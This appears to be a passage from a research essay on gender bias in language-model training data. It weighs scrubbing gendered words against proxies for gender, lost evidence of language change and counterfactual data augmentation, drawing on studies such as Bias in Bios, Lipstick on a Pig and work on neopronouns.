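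In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built a system that makes French text gender-neutral by replacing masculine plurals, which French also uses for mixed groups, with collective nouns. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" ("avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes "le lectorat assidu finance le journal" ("the avid readership funds the newspaper"). Changing the noun also requires changing the article, adjective and verb.

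On 500 sentences that the researchers had neutralized by hand, the best version of their system had a word error rate of about 4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for unchanged text. Its errors amounted to nearly a third of the edits needed, compared with about a twentieth for the English rules. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the French output contained 169 grammatical errors, mostly in adjectives and verbs. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024, did almost as well when the prompt supplied the right collective noun. Without the noun, its error rate was 12.3 percent, barely better than leaving the text unchanged. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

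Some of the errors changed the meaning. In one sentence, an army regrets the loss of an armoured vehicle that its soldiers had destroyed. The system replaced "the soldiers" with "the army", so in the new version the whole army destroyed the vehicle and then regretted the loss. The method also works only for groups, because it relies on collective nouns. It can replace "les danseurs" ("the dancers") with "le ballet", but it has no such noun for a single dancer.

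## Why bias survives the removal of gendered words

Even if developers deleted or replaced every gendered word in a corpus without mistakes, a model trained on the result could still learn differences between men and women from names, jobs, hobbies and style. The corpus would also contain no more examples of non-binary people, or of the pronoun "xe" in use, than before.

### Proxies for gender

A proxy is a word or detail that lets a model infer gender even though it is not itself gendered. For example, a web page with its gendered words removed might still say that Jennifer trained as a midwife and bakes at weekends, and most readers would assume that Jennifer is a woman.

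Even weak proxies are informative in combination. Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of text about women and men, and a text contains several details, each $r_i$ times as common in text about women. If the details are independent of one another, the odds that the text is about a woman are

$$\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n.$$

A detail that is 1.5 times as common for women as for men gives a 60 percent chance that the person is a woman. Five such details raise the chance to about 88 percent. Real details overlap, so they add less than this, but a model can still guess well when no single word reveals the person's gender.

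*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of scrubbing gendered words. It used 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence that stated the person's occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers cut that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest, once with the remaining text intact and once after deleting the person's first name, "Mr", "Mrs", "Ms" and all forms of "he" and "she".

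Researchers trained classifiers to tell whether a biography scrubbed of gendered words was about a man or a woman. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so knowing the occupation did not help and guessing would be right half the time. A simple classifier that used only which words appeared was right 65.5 percent of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2 percent of the time.

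A more thorough scrub would probably have left less gender information in the text. The researchers had not removed "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" or "female", the words to which the neural network gave the most weight. But so many other words correlated with gender that the researchers considered it infeasible to delete them all.

The gender classifiers were also trained with labels for each person's gender, which a pretrained language model would not have. The occupation classifiers had no such labels, so they are a better guide to the effects of scrubbing. For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the shares of women and men whose job the classifier identified correctly. With the full text, the simplest classifier identified 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than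 the field contains, since women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons but only 11.6 percent of those it identified correctly.

Scrubbing narrowed these gaps with almost no loss of overall accuracy, though some remained very large. The paper reports the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each occupation, but not the average gap before and after scrubbing. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the simplest classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for one that used word embeddings, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network. These figures show that the classifiers still tended to do worse on women in jobs with a low share of women, though they don't measure the size of the gap.

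After scrubbing, the neural network gave more weight to the word "women", so it was probably using the word in place of the missing pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the sound of a player's shoes can still reveal gender. Some orchestras also put down a carpet for this reason.

In the doctoral thesis *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) repeated the gender test with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. After Jourdan changed every first name to "Sam" and used a dictionary to replace gendered words with neutral ones, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 99 to 90 percent.

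This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65 to 68 percent. Jourdan describes no balancing by occupation, so RoBERTa could use a person's job as a clue. For example, a model that answered "man" for every surgeon in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set would be right about 85 percent of the time. RoBERTa also trained on several times as many biographies. But a pretraining corpus isn't balanced by occupation either, so Jourdan's figure may be closer to how well a language model could infer gender from scrubbed biographies.

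### Newer tests on letters and résumés

Research confirms that gender can remain detectable after gendered words are removed or replaced, but how easily depends heavily on the kind of text. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found a weak signal in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. The researchers replaced applicants' names with placeholders and changed male words to female ones, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother", so that every letter seemed to be about a woman. They then trained models to identify the applicant's real gender.

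DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, identified whether a letter was for a man or a woman with 99.9 percent accuracy when the letters still had their gendered words, and 63.3 percent on the altered letters. Because 69 percent of the letters were for men, answering "man" every time would have beaten the second figure, which the researchers describe as well above chance. A fairer measure averages the model's accuracy on letters for women (40.3 percent) and for men (74.0 percent), which gives 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

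The researchers then masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that seemed to reveal gender most strongly, such as "humanitarian" and "delightful" for women and "military" and "combat" for men. DistilBERT's average accuracy across the two genders barely changed, at 56 percent. Llama 2's overall accuracy rose from 61 to 69 percent, apparently because it began to label almost every letter as a man's. Alexander and colleagues warn that removing such words also hides applicants' real experience and strengths.

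Gender was much easier to recover from résumés written by chatbots. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles. They combined each profile with 40 names, half male and half female, so men and women had identical qualifications. They then removed the names and merged gendered job titles into a single form, so "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", the male and female words for a specialist, both became "Fach-mann/-frau". They trained a simple classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the name had been male or female. Guessing would be right half the time.

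| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy | Word that pointed to a woman | Words that pointed to a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | Fachkraft | Fach-mann/-frau |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | Fachkraft | Profi ("pro") |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | Fachkraft | Sport, ergebnisorientiert ("goal-oriented") |

German writers often use "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, to be inclusive, but the models used it mainly in résumés with female names. GPT-4o-mini used the gendered title more often for men, so even the merged form "Fach-mann/-frau" was associated with men.

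The same could happen in English. If writers tend to use "chairman" for men and "chairperson" for women, software that changes only "chairman" to "chair" leaves two neutral words that still correlate with gender. Merging all the synonyms might fix much of this, since the classifiers for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini used only about five to seven words on average. Leininger and colleagues recommend this kind of step but did not test it.

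Hobbies can reveal gender too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to résumés without names, and asked models to infer the applicants' gender. The models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.911 to 0.980. Most of the clues came from hobbies and activities. But the researchers had deliberately chosen stereotypical details, such as building custom PCs for the men's résumés and baking pastries for the women's. The experiment shows that models can use stereotypes to infer gender, but it doesn't measure how often real résumés reveal gender.

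An applicant's college is another possible proxy for gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a test that added college affiliations to anonymized résumés to signal an applicant's race. A women's college could signal gender in the same way.

Language models also use names to interpret occupations, and occupations to interpret names. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four newer open models, including Llama 3.1, on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, putting different first names into the same biography. The models were better at identifying jobs held mostly by women when the name was typically female, and jobs held mostly by men when it was typically male. Mentioning that someone was a nurse also moved the model's internal representation of the person's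 name towards female, while "comedian" moved it towards male. Removing only pronouns leaves both names and occupations in the text.

### Word embeddings after the gender direction is removed

An older experiment on word embeddings helps to explain why bias can survive when its most obvious form disappears. The 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues treats the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction. For a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", it subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along that direction. If $w$ is the word's embedding and $g$ is the gender direction, both scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

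$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g.$$

After this change, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But the similarity between two altered words $w'$ and $v'$ is

$$w' \cdot v' = w \cdot v - (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g),$$

which is usually close to what it was before. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.20 along the gender direction. The method lowers their similarity by only 0.04, to 0.56.

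Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained in the relations between words. They examined embeddings from this method and from a 2018 method that tries to confine gender to a single number, which users can then drop. For each, they took the 500 words most strongly linked to men and the 500 most strongly linked to women in the original embeddings, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted the 1,000 words into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gender-linked words and used it to predict the gender associated with 4,000 others.

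| Method | Grouping accuracy, before | After | Prediction accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Confine gender to one number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Even after methods to reduce gender bias had altered the embedding of "nurse", it was still near those of "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide bias. Their tests show that someone can recover the old associations from the embeddings, but not that a system using the embeddings would treat women and men differently. The tests also used the words most strongly linked to gender, for which recovery should be easiest.

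A model that had never read "he" or "she" might still place "nurse" and "receptionist" close together, but no pronouns would mark them as female. It could learn that connection later, from fine-tuning or from a few pronouns that the filtering missed. Something similar happened in *Bias in Bios*, where a neural network trained on scrubbed biographies gave "she" a great deal of weight when tested on unscrubbed ones. The paper attributes this to the network's word embeddings, which came from ordinary web text full of "he" and "she".

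An and colleagues also found a gender direction in newer models. In Llama 3.1, a name's position along that one direction predicted its usual gender with 75 percent accuracy, about as well as the full embedding did. They did not remove the direction, so their study did not test Gonen and Goldberg's main result.

### Sentences without gendered associations

If models inferred gender only from words associated with it, they should have no preference between "he" and "she" in a sentence without such words. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* on 28 models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, all of which are now old.

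They first measured how often each word in the Pile appeared near "he" and "she". Their score for a word $w$ is

$$\delta(w) = \mathrm{PMI}(w, \text{she}) - \mathrm{PMI}(w, \text{he}),$$

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. A positive score links a word to "she" and a negative score links it to "he". The researchers chose 500 words with scores near zero, from a range that included "time", "good" and "work", and had ChatGPT write sentences that combined each word with a pronoun. They made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun, discarded pairs that sounded unnatural and filtered out those containing a word with a strong score. One pair was "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here".

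Belem and colleagues counted a model as neutral on a pair if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9 to 41 percent of pairs. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) gives an opposite example, a sentence about planning "adventurous vacations every year", for which most models preferred "she". A stricter limit on gendered words hardly changed the scores for the shortest sentences. The researchers looked for a pattern that would explain the preferences but found none.

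Part of the explanation may be the score itself, which ignores the fact that "he" is more common than "she". A word with a score of zero appears near each pronoun in proportion to how common that pronoun is:

$$\delta(w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{P(w, \text{he})}{P(w, \text{she})} = \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}.$$

In Hossain and colleagues' counts for the Pile, "he" is about 2.4 times as common as "she". A word with a score of zero would therefore appear near "he" about 2.4 times as often as near "she". A model that predicted the pronoun from only such words and matched the corpus exactly would give "he" about 2.4 times the probability of "she" and fail the test.

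This can't be the whole explanation, because some models, including OLMo-7B, leaned towards "she" on the new sentences. To the extent that it is right, removing pronouns would reduce the bias, but removing associated words would not. All 28 models were trained on unscrubbed text, so the experiment does not show how biased a model trained on scrubbed text would be.

The researchers left out singular "they" because ChatGPT's sentences with it were ungrammatical. Even a model with a perfect score might therefore always choose between "he" and "she".

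### Missing examples

Deleting words from a corpus cannot add examples that it never contained. Suppose a small corpus has 1,000 passages, each about one person and using one kind of pronoun. The table shows the number of passages before scrubbing, after deleting every passage with "he" or "she", and after changing both pronouns to "they".

| Passages | Before | After deletion | After neutralization |
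|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| "she" | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| "they" for someone whose gender is unknown | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| "they" for a non-binary person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "xe" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "they" in place of "he" or "she" | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Deletion raises the share of passages with "xe" from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a model trained on the remaining text would probably use the word more often. But it would still have only one passage to learn from. If that passage is "Xe missed the train", the training data doesn't include "xem" or "xyr", and the model can't learn that they belong to the same set of pronouns as "xe". The developers could collect ten times as much raw text and scrub it, which would bring the corpus back to 1,000 passages and give them about ten with "xe". But the extra examples would come from collecting more text, and the developers would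 have them even without scrubbing.

Neutralization would help more with Alex, the nurse in the hospital newsletter. With 999 of the 1,000 passages using singular "they", the model would probably write "they" when a text leaves gender open. But only four of those passages would be about a non-binary person, the same number as before. The model would learn nothing new about non-binary people's work or families, and the word "nonbinary" would be just as rare. The model might also learn to use "they" for everyone, including people who have said they use "xe" or "she". To teach a model how people use "xe", developers have to add text that contains it.

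### Gender and narrow technical knowledge

The best argument for removing gendered text is that filtering has already worked for dangerous knowledge, as in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. If developers removed "he" and "she" as thoroughly, the resulting model might also rarely write either word.

But O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works equally well for every kind of behaviour. They cite two other studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, where the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts after safety training than unfiltered ones. They also tested versions of one of these filtered models, which did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

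O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data may work better for removing knowledge than for removing propensities. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to infer it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write toxic text, does not depend on any precise fact. They present this as speculation, and neither they nor the studies they cite tested gender.

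Binary gender bias is more like a propensity than like technical knowledge. A filter for "he" and "she" would have to remove several times as many documents as the biology filter did, and many of the remaining documents would still contain clues to gender. When most people in the text are either men or women, a model can make a good guess at someone's gender from several weak clues, but it can't work out a laboratory procedure from any number of vague hints.

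A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so once people started using the model, it would also be harder to keep it ignorant of gender than of dangerous biology. A company can try to keep dangerous biology out of a chatbot's prompts and search results, but users will write "he", "she" and "my husband" all the time.

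## What a scrubbed corpus would hide about language change

Scrubbing would also erase much of the evidence of how English is changing. Many writers have replaced "chairman" with "chair", and some now use "they" for a particular non-binary person. Such deliberate changes are called gendered language reform.

A historian may want to measure how usage has shifted, for instance by comparing newspapers from different decades. A chatbot's developer wants the model to keep up with the change, so that it can use new words as people do now and still understand the old ones. Scrubbing the corpus would ruin the historian's measurement if no unscrubbed copy remained. The effect on the chatbot is less clear, because unscrubbed text also causes problems.

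### Measuring how usage has shifted

Suppose a newspaper archive contains 1,000 mentions of committee heads from the 1970s and 1,000 from the 2010s. Writers use "chairman" in 95 percent of the earlier mentions and 55 percent of the later ones, and "chair" in the rest. The table shows what a historian would find in the original archive and in two scrubbed copies.

| Text | "Chairman" in the 1970s | "Chairman" in the 2010s | Measured shift |
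|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 40 points |
| After neutralization | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 points |
| After deletion | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 | 0 points |

Neutralization turns two words into one, so nobody can recover the original shares from the edited text. The measured shift would be zero whether "chairman" fell or rose by 40 points. Deletion leaves weak evidence of a change, because "chair" is nine times as common in the later decade, but the historian couldn't tell whether writers had changed their usage or newspapers had started to cover more committees.

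Researchers can also measure changes in what people associate with women and men. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used nine sets of word embeddings, each trained on mostly American text from a different decade of the 20th century. For each decade, they averaged the embeddings of words such as "he" and "him" to get a point $m$ for men, and did the same with words such as "she" and "her" to get a point $f$ for women. They then compared the distances from these points to a list of $N$ other words, such as occupations:

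$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\lVert w_i - m\rVert - \lVert w_i - f\rVert\bigr).$$

A negative score means that the words are closer to men on average. The score for occupations was negative but moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of those jobs rose in the US census. The scale stayed consistent, so a score of −0.05 for an occupation corresponded to a workforce that was about 12 percent women in every decade.

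The adjectives associated with women changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for intelligence became more associated with women over the century, while words for appearance showed no significant trend. "Hysterical" was one of the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top 100 by 1990, although Garg and colleagues warn that the rankings of single words are noisy. Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024) have since applied a similar measure to newer models, including BERT and GPT-2, that were further trained on historical text.

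Neutralization would make this measure useless. If it replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and "man" and "woman" with "person", $m$ and $f$ would be the same point and every score would be zero.

First names could partly replace the missing words, since scrubbing leaves them in. Garg and colleagues used surnames similarly to study ethnic stereotypes. First names could show whether writers came to associate women more closely with engineering, but not whether they stopped writing "lady engineer". Names also change gender over time. Leslie, for example, used to be mainly a man's name.

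Even unscrubbed text can give an incomplete measurement. Garg and colleagues considered only men and women, citing technical limitations, so their study could not show how writing about non-binary people had changed.

### Using a model's guesses as a measure

The embedding researchers trained a new set of embeddings for each decade. Another approach uses one existing model to find where a writer departs from common usage. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert, 2026) took sentences from novels that contained "man", "woman", "person" or their plurals, hid that word, and recorded RoBERTa's five most likely words for the gap. If the writer used "woman" and RoBERTa predicts "man", the writer has put a woman where most English text would lead a reader to expect a man.

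The researchers compared 336 works from a series of science fiction classics with 700 randomly chosen general novels. After removing sentences in which "man" meant people in general, they drew 500 sentences per word from each collection in each of five rounds. A Gemini model then sorted RoBERTa's guesses into categories. The table shows the main results as percentages. The remaining guesses fell into other categories.

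| Hidden word | RoBERTa's guess | General fiction | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, women | Female | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| woman, women | Male | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| woman, women | Neutral | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| man, men | Male | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| man, men | Female | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| man, men | Neutral | 27.7 | 30.1 |
| person, people | Neutral | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| person, people | Male | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| person, people | Female | 7.5 | 5.1 |

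In general fiction, RoBERTa predicted a male term for a hidden "woman" about twice as often as a female term for a hidden "man" (16.8 percent against 8.2). A 1920 novel calls a Dr Reynolds "a skilful young woman", and when "woman" was hidden, RoBERTa gave "man" a probability of 0.70. In an 1867 novel, a "strong man" weeps like a child, and RoBERTa gave "woman" the same probability when "man" was hidden.

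Even when the hidden word was "person", RoBERTa tended to guess a male word. In Pat Cadigan's *Synners*, the person who invented brain sockets is a woman, but RoBERTa's first guess was "man" and none of its top five guesses was female. RoBERTa also assigned a gender where the text ruled one out. In Ian McDonald's *Desolation Road*, an angel turns into a beautiful young "person of indeterminate gender", but RoBERTa gave "woman" a probability of 0.50 and "man" 0.17 in place of "person".

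Neutral guesses were 2 to 5 percentage points more common in science fiction than in general fiction for all three words, but RoBERTa guessed a male term for "woman" about equally often in both. Liu and colleagues conclude that science fiction makes gendered words somewhat easier to replace with neutral ones without weakening the male default.

Some of the difference between the genres could come from when the works were written. Liu and colleagues describe the two collections as covering the same period, but the works they name from general fiction all date from 1920 or earlier, while their science fiction examples run from 1901 to 2002. If the full samples are similarly uneven, the extra neutral guesses might partly reflect newer English. The researchers did not compare decades because the samples would have been too small, though they suggest doing so with larger collections. Their method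 could therefore be used to measure change over time, but they have not yet used it that way.

The method needs a model that has learned from ordinary gendered text. A copy of RoBERTa trained only on neutralized text would never have read "man" or "woman". It would probably guess "person" for Dr Reynolds and the man who weeps, and every male and female figure in the table would fall to about zero. A model calls the nurse Alex "she" because it has learned to associate nurses with women. Researchers can use the same association to detect when a novelist departs from it.

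### Understanding old and new forms

A chatbot that keeps up with changes in English still has to handle older forms, because people ask chatbots to summarize old letters, estimate when someone wrote a document and explain why an organization changed its rules.

Gendered words help date a document. In the invented newspaper archive, a mention that uses "chair" has a 90 percent chance of coming from the 2010s (450 of 500), and one that uses "chairman" has a 63 percent chance of coming from the 1970s (950 of 1,500). After neutralization, every mention uses "chair" and is equally likely to come from either decade. A single word is weak evidence, but a long document may contain dozens of gendered words, which together give stronger evidence of its date.

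A real model has learned to link gendered pronouns to dates. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (Beelen and van Strien, 2022) further trained DistilBERT on 19th-century British newspapers, with the year of publication at the start of each passage. It then tested the model on a sentence from 1866, when Victoria was queen, with the pronoun before "Majesty" hidden. The model's top prediction was "her" when the sentence was labeled "1860", and "his" when it was labeled "1810", when George III was king. The model could also predict a hidden year from the text. For an 1856 passage about the Crimean War, its top predictions were 1854, 1855 and 1856. Neutralizing the newspapers would turn both "her Majesty" and "his Majesty" into "their Majesty", removing the difference between the two reigns' pronouns.

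Scrubbing would do the most damage to text about the language reforms themselves. Neutralization would change an old newspaper report that a council voted to replace "chairman" with "chair" into a report that it voted to replace "chair" with "chair". Deletion would remove the report altogether. A model trained on neutralized minutes from the 1950s might also generate the false claim that committees of the time already used the title "chair". Researchers would be unable to test which of "congressman", "congresswoman" and "congressperson" a scrubbed model is most likely to use, the kind of choice that *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) examines, because the model's training data would contain only one of the three.

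This damage is only predicted, because nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how well scrubbed and unscrubbed models track language change. The closest pair is 1965BERT and MOBERT, but Schaefer and Roberts tested only the models' pronoun choices. A direct test would train one model on dated text and another on a neutralized copy of it, then ask both to date documents and explain reforms.

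### How ordinary text can hold a model back

Leaving a corpus untouched does not ensure that a model will keep up with new usage. In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) tested how well BERT models handled gender-neutral pronouns in Danish, English and Swedish. They started from an earlier Swedish experiment, in which other researchers tracked people's eyes as they read pairs of sentences. In one pair, a 70-year-old vacuums the living room, and then "he" or the gender-neutral "hen" expects visitors. The researchers found no evidence that Swedish speakers had more trouble processing "hen" than "he" or "she".

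Brandl and colleagues gave all 384 sentence pairs to a Swedish BERT model and translated them for Danish and English ones. They measured perplexity, which grows as a model finds text more surprising. If $L$ is the total prediction penalty for a text of $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexities are not comparable across languages, so the researchers set the value for "he" and "she" to 1 in each language.

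| Language | Pronoun | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| English | they | 1.49 |
| English | xe | 2.37 |
| Danish | de ("they") | 1.21 |
| Danish | høn (a neopronoun) | 3.35 |
| Swedish | hen | 1.80 |

All five increases were statistically significant. In a separate English test, a program identified which of two people a pronoun referred to about 43 percent of the time for "she", 44 percent for "he", 28 percent for "they" and never for "xe". On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, changing the pronouns mostly made little difference, similar to the effect of replacing full stops with exclamation marks.

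The evidence for a contrast with human readers is limited. The eye-tracking experiment covered only Swedish, and Brandl and colleagues cite an earlier English study in which singular "they" slowed readers down. They also found no meaningful correlation between the Swedish model's perplexity and the readers' eye movements, perhaps because the eye-tracking data were sparse. The models they tested are also old, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 use "xe" correctly in short tests when a prompt states the pronoun. Still, the results show that models trained on unscrubbed text can lag behind a change that many people have accepted. Brandl and colleagues worry that such models could slow the spread of new pronouns.

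In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that language models can fall behind social change. Social movements introduce new words and new ways of describing people, but a model learns from text that already exists. Because retraining a large model is expensive, a company may keep using one that produces older and less inclusive language after many people have stopped using it. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock". They point out that, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered new shootings and also created and updated articles about past ones. A model trained before those edits would have learned the earlier account.

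The invented archive shows how this can happen even in a corpus that includes new text. Suppose 90 percent of a corpus's mentions come from the decade when "chairman" had a 95 percent share, and 10 percent come from the decade when it had 55 percent. The overall share is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 91\%.$$

A model that matched the corpus and had no information about a text's date would give "chairman" a probability of 91 percent, well above its current share. Schaefer and Roberts found an effect in the same direction in BERT, which became much less likely to choose "they" after further training on old medical abstracts.

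Bender and colleagues support their argument with examples but do not test it experimentally. Their point about cost has also weakened, since companies now release new models far more often, although they rarely disclose how often they repeat full pretraining. But more frequent training would not remove the old text from the corpus.

The argument is a reason not to leave a corpus untouched, but Bender and colleagues do not recommend scrubbing. They criticize C4's list of banned words for suppressing text from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. They would rather developers choose carefully what to include than try to remove bad text afterwards.

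Talat and Lauscher (2022), in *Back to the Future*, are more willing to change the text that models learn from. They argue that no corpus is a faithful account of the past, because people choose what to collect and usually favour dominant groups. They therefore propose deliberately changing the past that a corpus presents to models. To illustrate this, they replaced "he" and "she" with "xe" throughout a collection of Wikipedia text and trained RoBERTa further on the result. The embeddings for forms of "xe" became closer to the embedding for "person" than those for "he" and "she" were. The experiment did not test whether the model could use "xe" correctly for a particular person.

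Talat and Lauscher concede that someone could use the same technique to erase a group from history. A neutralized corpus also can't show a shift from "chairman" to "chair". The original corpus is selective, as they say, but it can still show that shift if the selection does not change much between decades. Talat and Lauscher also tried a version that stores the new training in small extra layers and leaves the original model unchanged. It had a milder effect, but a developer can switch the layers off when someone needs the older usage.

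### Archives, research models and date labels

Someone who favours scrubbing could reply that developers can train on a scrubbed copy and archive the original text. At about four characters per token, three trillion tokens of English would take up roughly 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Historians with access to the archive could count uses of "chairman" as easily as before, which answers most of the objection about measurement. But the archive would not help someone who asks a chatbot trained on the scrubbed copy about an old letter.

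Researchers could also train their own models on the archive. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, trained a small model on text from each of five periods between 1750 and 1940, using only 10 million tokens per model. They compared these with copies of Llama 3 fine-tuned on the same text. The small models trained almost twice as fast and showed less influence from later periods. For example, the Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 gave "pound" as its first choice in a sentence where the word has a sense connected with cars.

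The small models were less fluent, however. For the periods after 1820, they scored 71 to 74 percent on a grammar test, while the fine-tuned models scored 81 to 84 percent. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) also concludes that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to remove modern influences, whereas pretraining only on old text can avoid them in principle. This suggests that a developer could not fully undo scrubbing by fine-tuning a neutralized model on old newspapers. Some of the neutral usage from pretraining would probably remain in its imitation of 1950s English.

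Larger models show a similar trade-off. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 866 questions drawn from English texts published between 1831 and 1930. One of them, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text written before 1930. It gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on 39.5 percent of fill-in questions, compared with 18.2 percent for a version of the same size trained on web text. A model like Talkie-1930 is therefore the better choice for a historian who wants to measure how likely a phrase was at the time.

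General models were much better at writing new passages in a period's style. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the best version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. But Underwood and colleagues found that the leading models still exaggerate the differences between past and present, for instance by making female characters too pious.

Date labels, as in Beelen and van Strien's newspaper model, would let one model learn both old and current usage. Underwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when they paired questions with the wrong historical setting, which shows that a large model can use such information. But the dates are hard to find. A web page may reprint a much older text, and even to date published books, Fittschen and colleagues had to combine author records with a library catalogue and a language model's estimates.

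Labels would also change a chatbot's default less than scrubbing would. In the invented archive, a label for the later decade would lower the probability of "chairman" from 91 to 55 percent. A chatbot that always picked the most probable word would keep writing "chairman" until fewer than half of current writers used it.

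## Adding and rewriting text instead of removing it

Developers can also keep the corpus and add the kinds of text it lacks. Most methods take existing sentences and change the gender of the people in them, while others collect writing by and about LGBTQ+ people. If the original sentences stay in the corpus, the model can still learn to write "she" for a woman who uses that pronoun.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

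Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences in which software has changed the gendered words. The table shows four versions of one sentence.

| Pronoun | Sentence |
|---|---|
| she (original) | The nurse said that she had left her badge at home. |
| he | The nurse said that he had left his badge at home. |
| they | The nurse said that they had left their badge at home. |
| xe | The nurse said that xe had left xyr badge at home. |

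Most research has used only the "he" and "she" versions. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a list of word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", to find Wikipedia sentences containing a listed word and replace it with its partner. For example, a sentence about a man who founded a church became one about a woman who founded a church. They note that producing "the person who" instead would require a list with neutral terms.

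Swapping "he" and "she" can reduce a stereotype without making a corpus less binary. In the invented corpus, "the nurse said that" occurs 1,000 times, mostly followed by "she". The table shows the effect of adding different copies of these sentences.

| Copies added | she | he | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 (70%) | 150 (15%) | 150 (15%) | 0 |
| A swapped copy of each "he" or "she" passage | 850 (46%) | 850 (46%) | 150 (8%) | 0 |
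| A "they" copy of each "he" or "she" passage | 700 (38%) | 150 (8%) | 1,000 (54%) | 0 |
| Every passage in all the other pronouns | 1,000 (25%) | 1,000 (25%) | 1,000 (25%) | 1,000 (25%) |

Adding swapped copies makes the nurse a man as often as a woman, but the share of "they" falls from 15 to 8 percent. Duplicating the "they" passages as well would keep it at 15 percent. Adding "they" copies makes "they" the most probable word but leaves "she" almost five times as common as "he". Adding every version fixes both problems but makes "xe" as common as "she", which is nothing like real usage. Developers therefore have to decide what the default should be before deciding how many copies of each kind to add.

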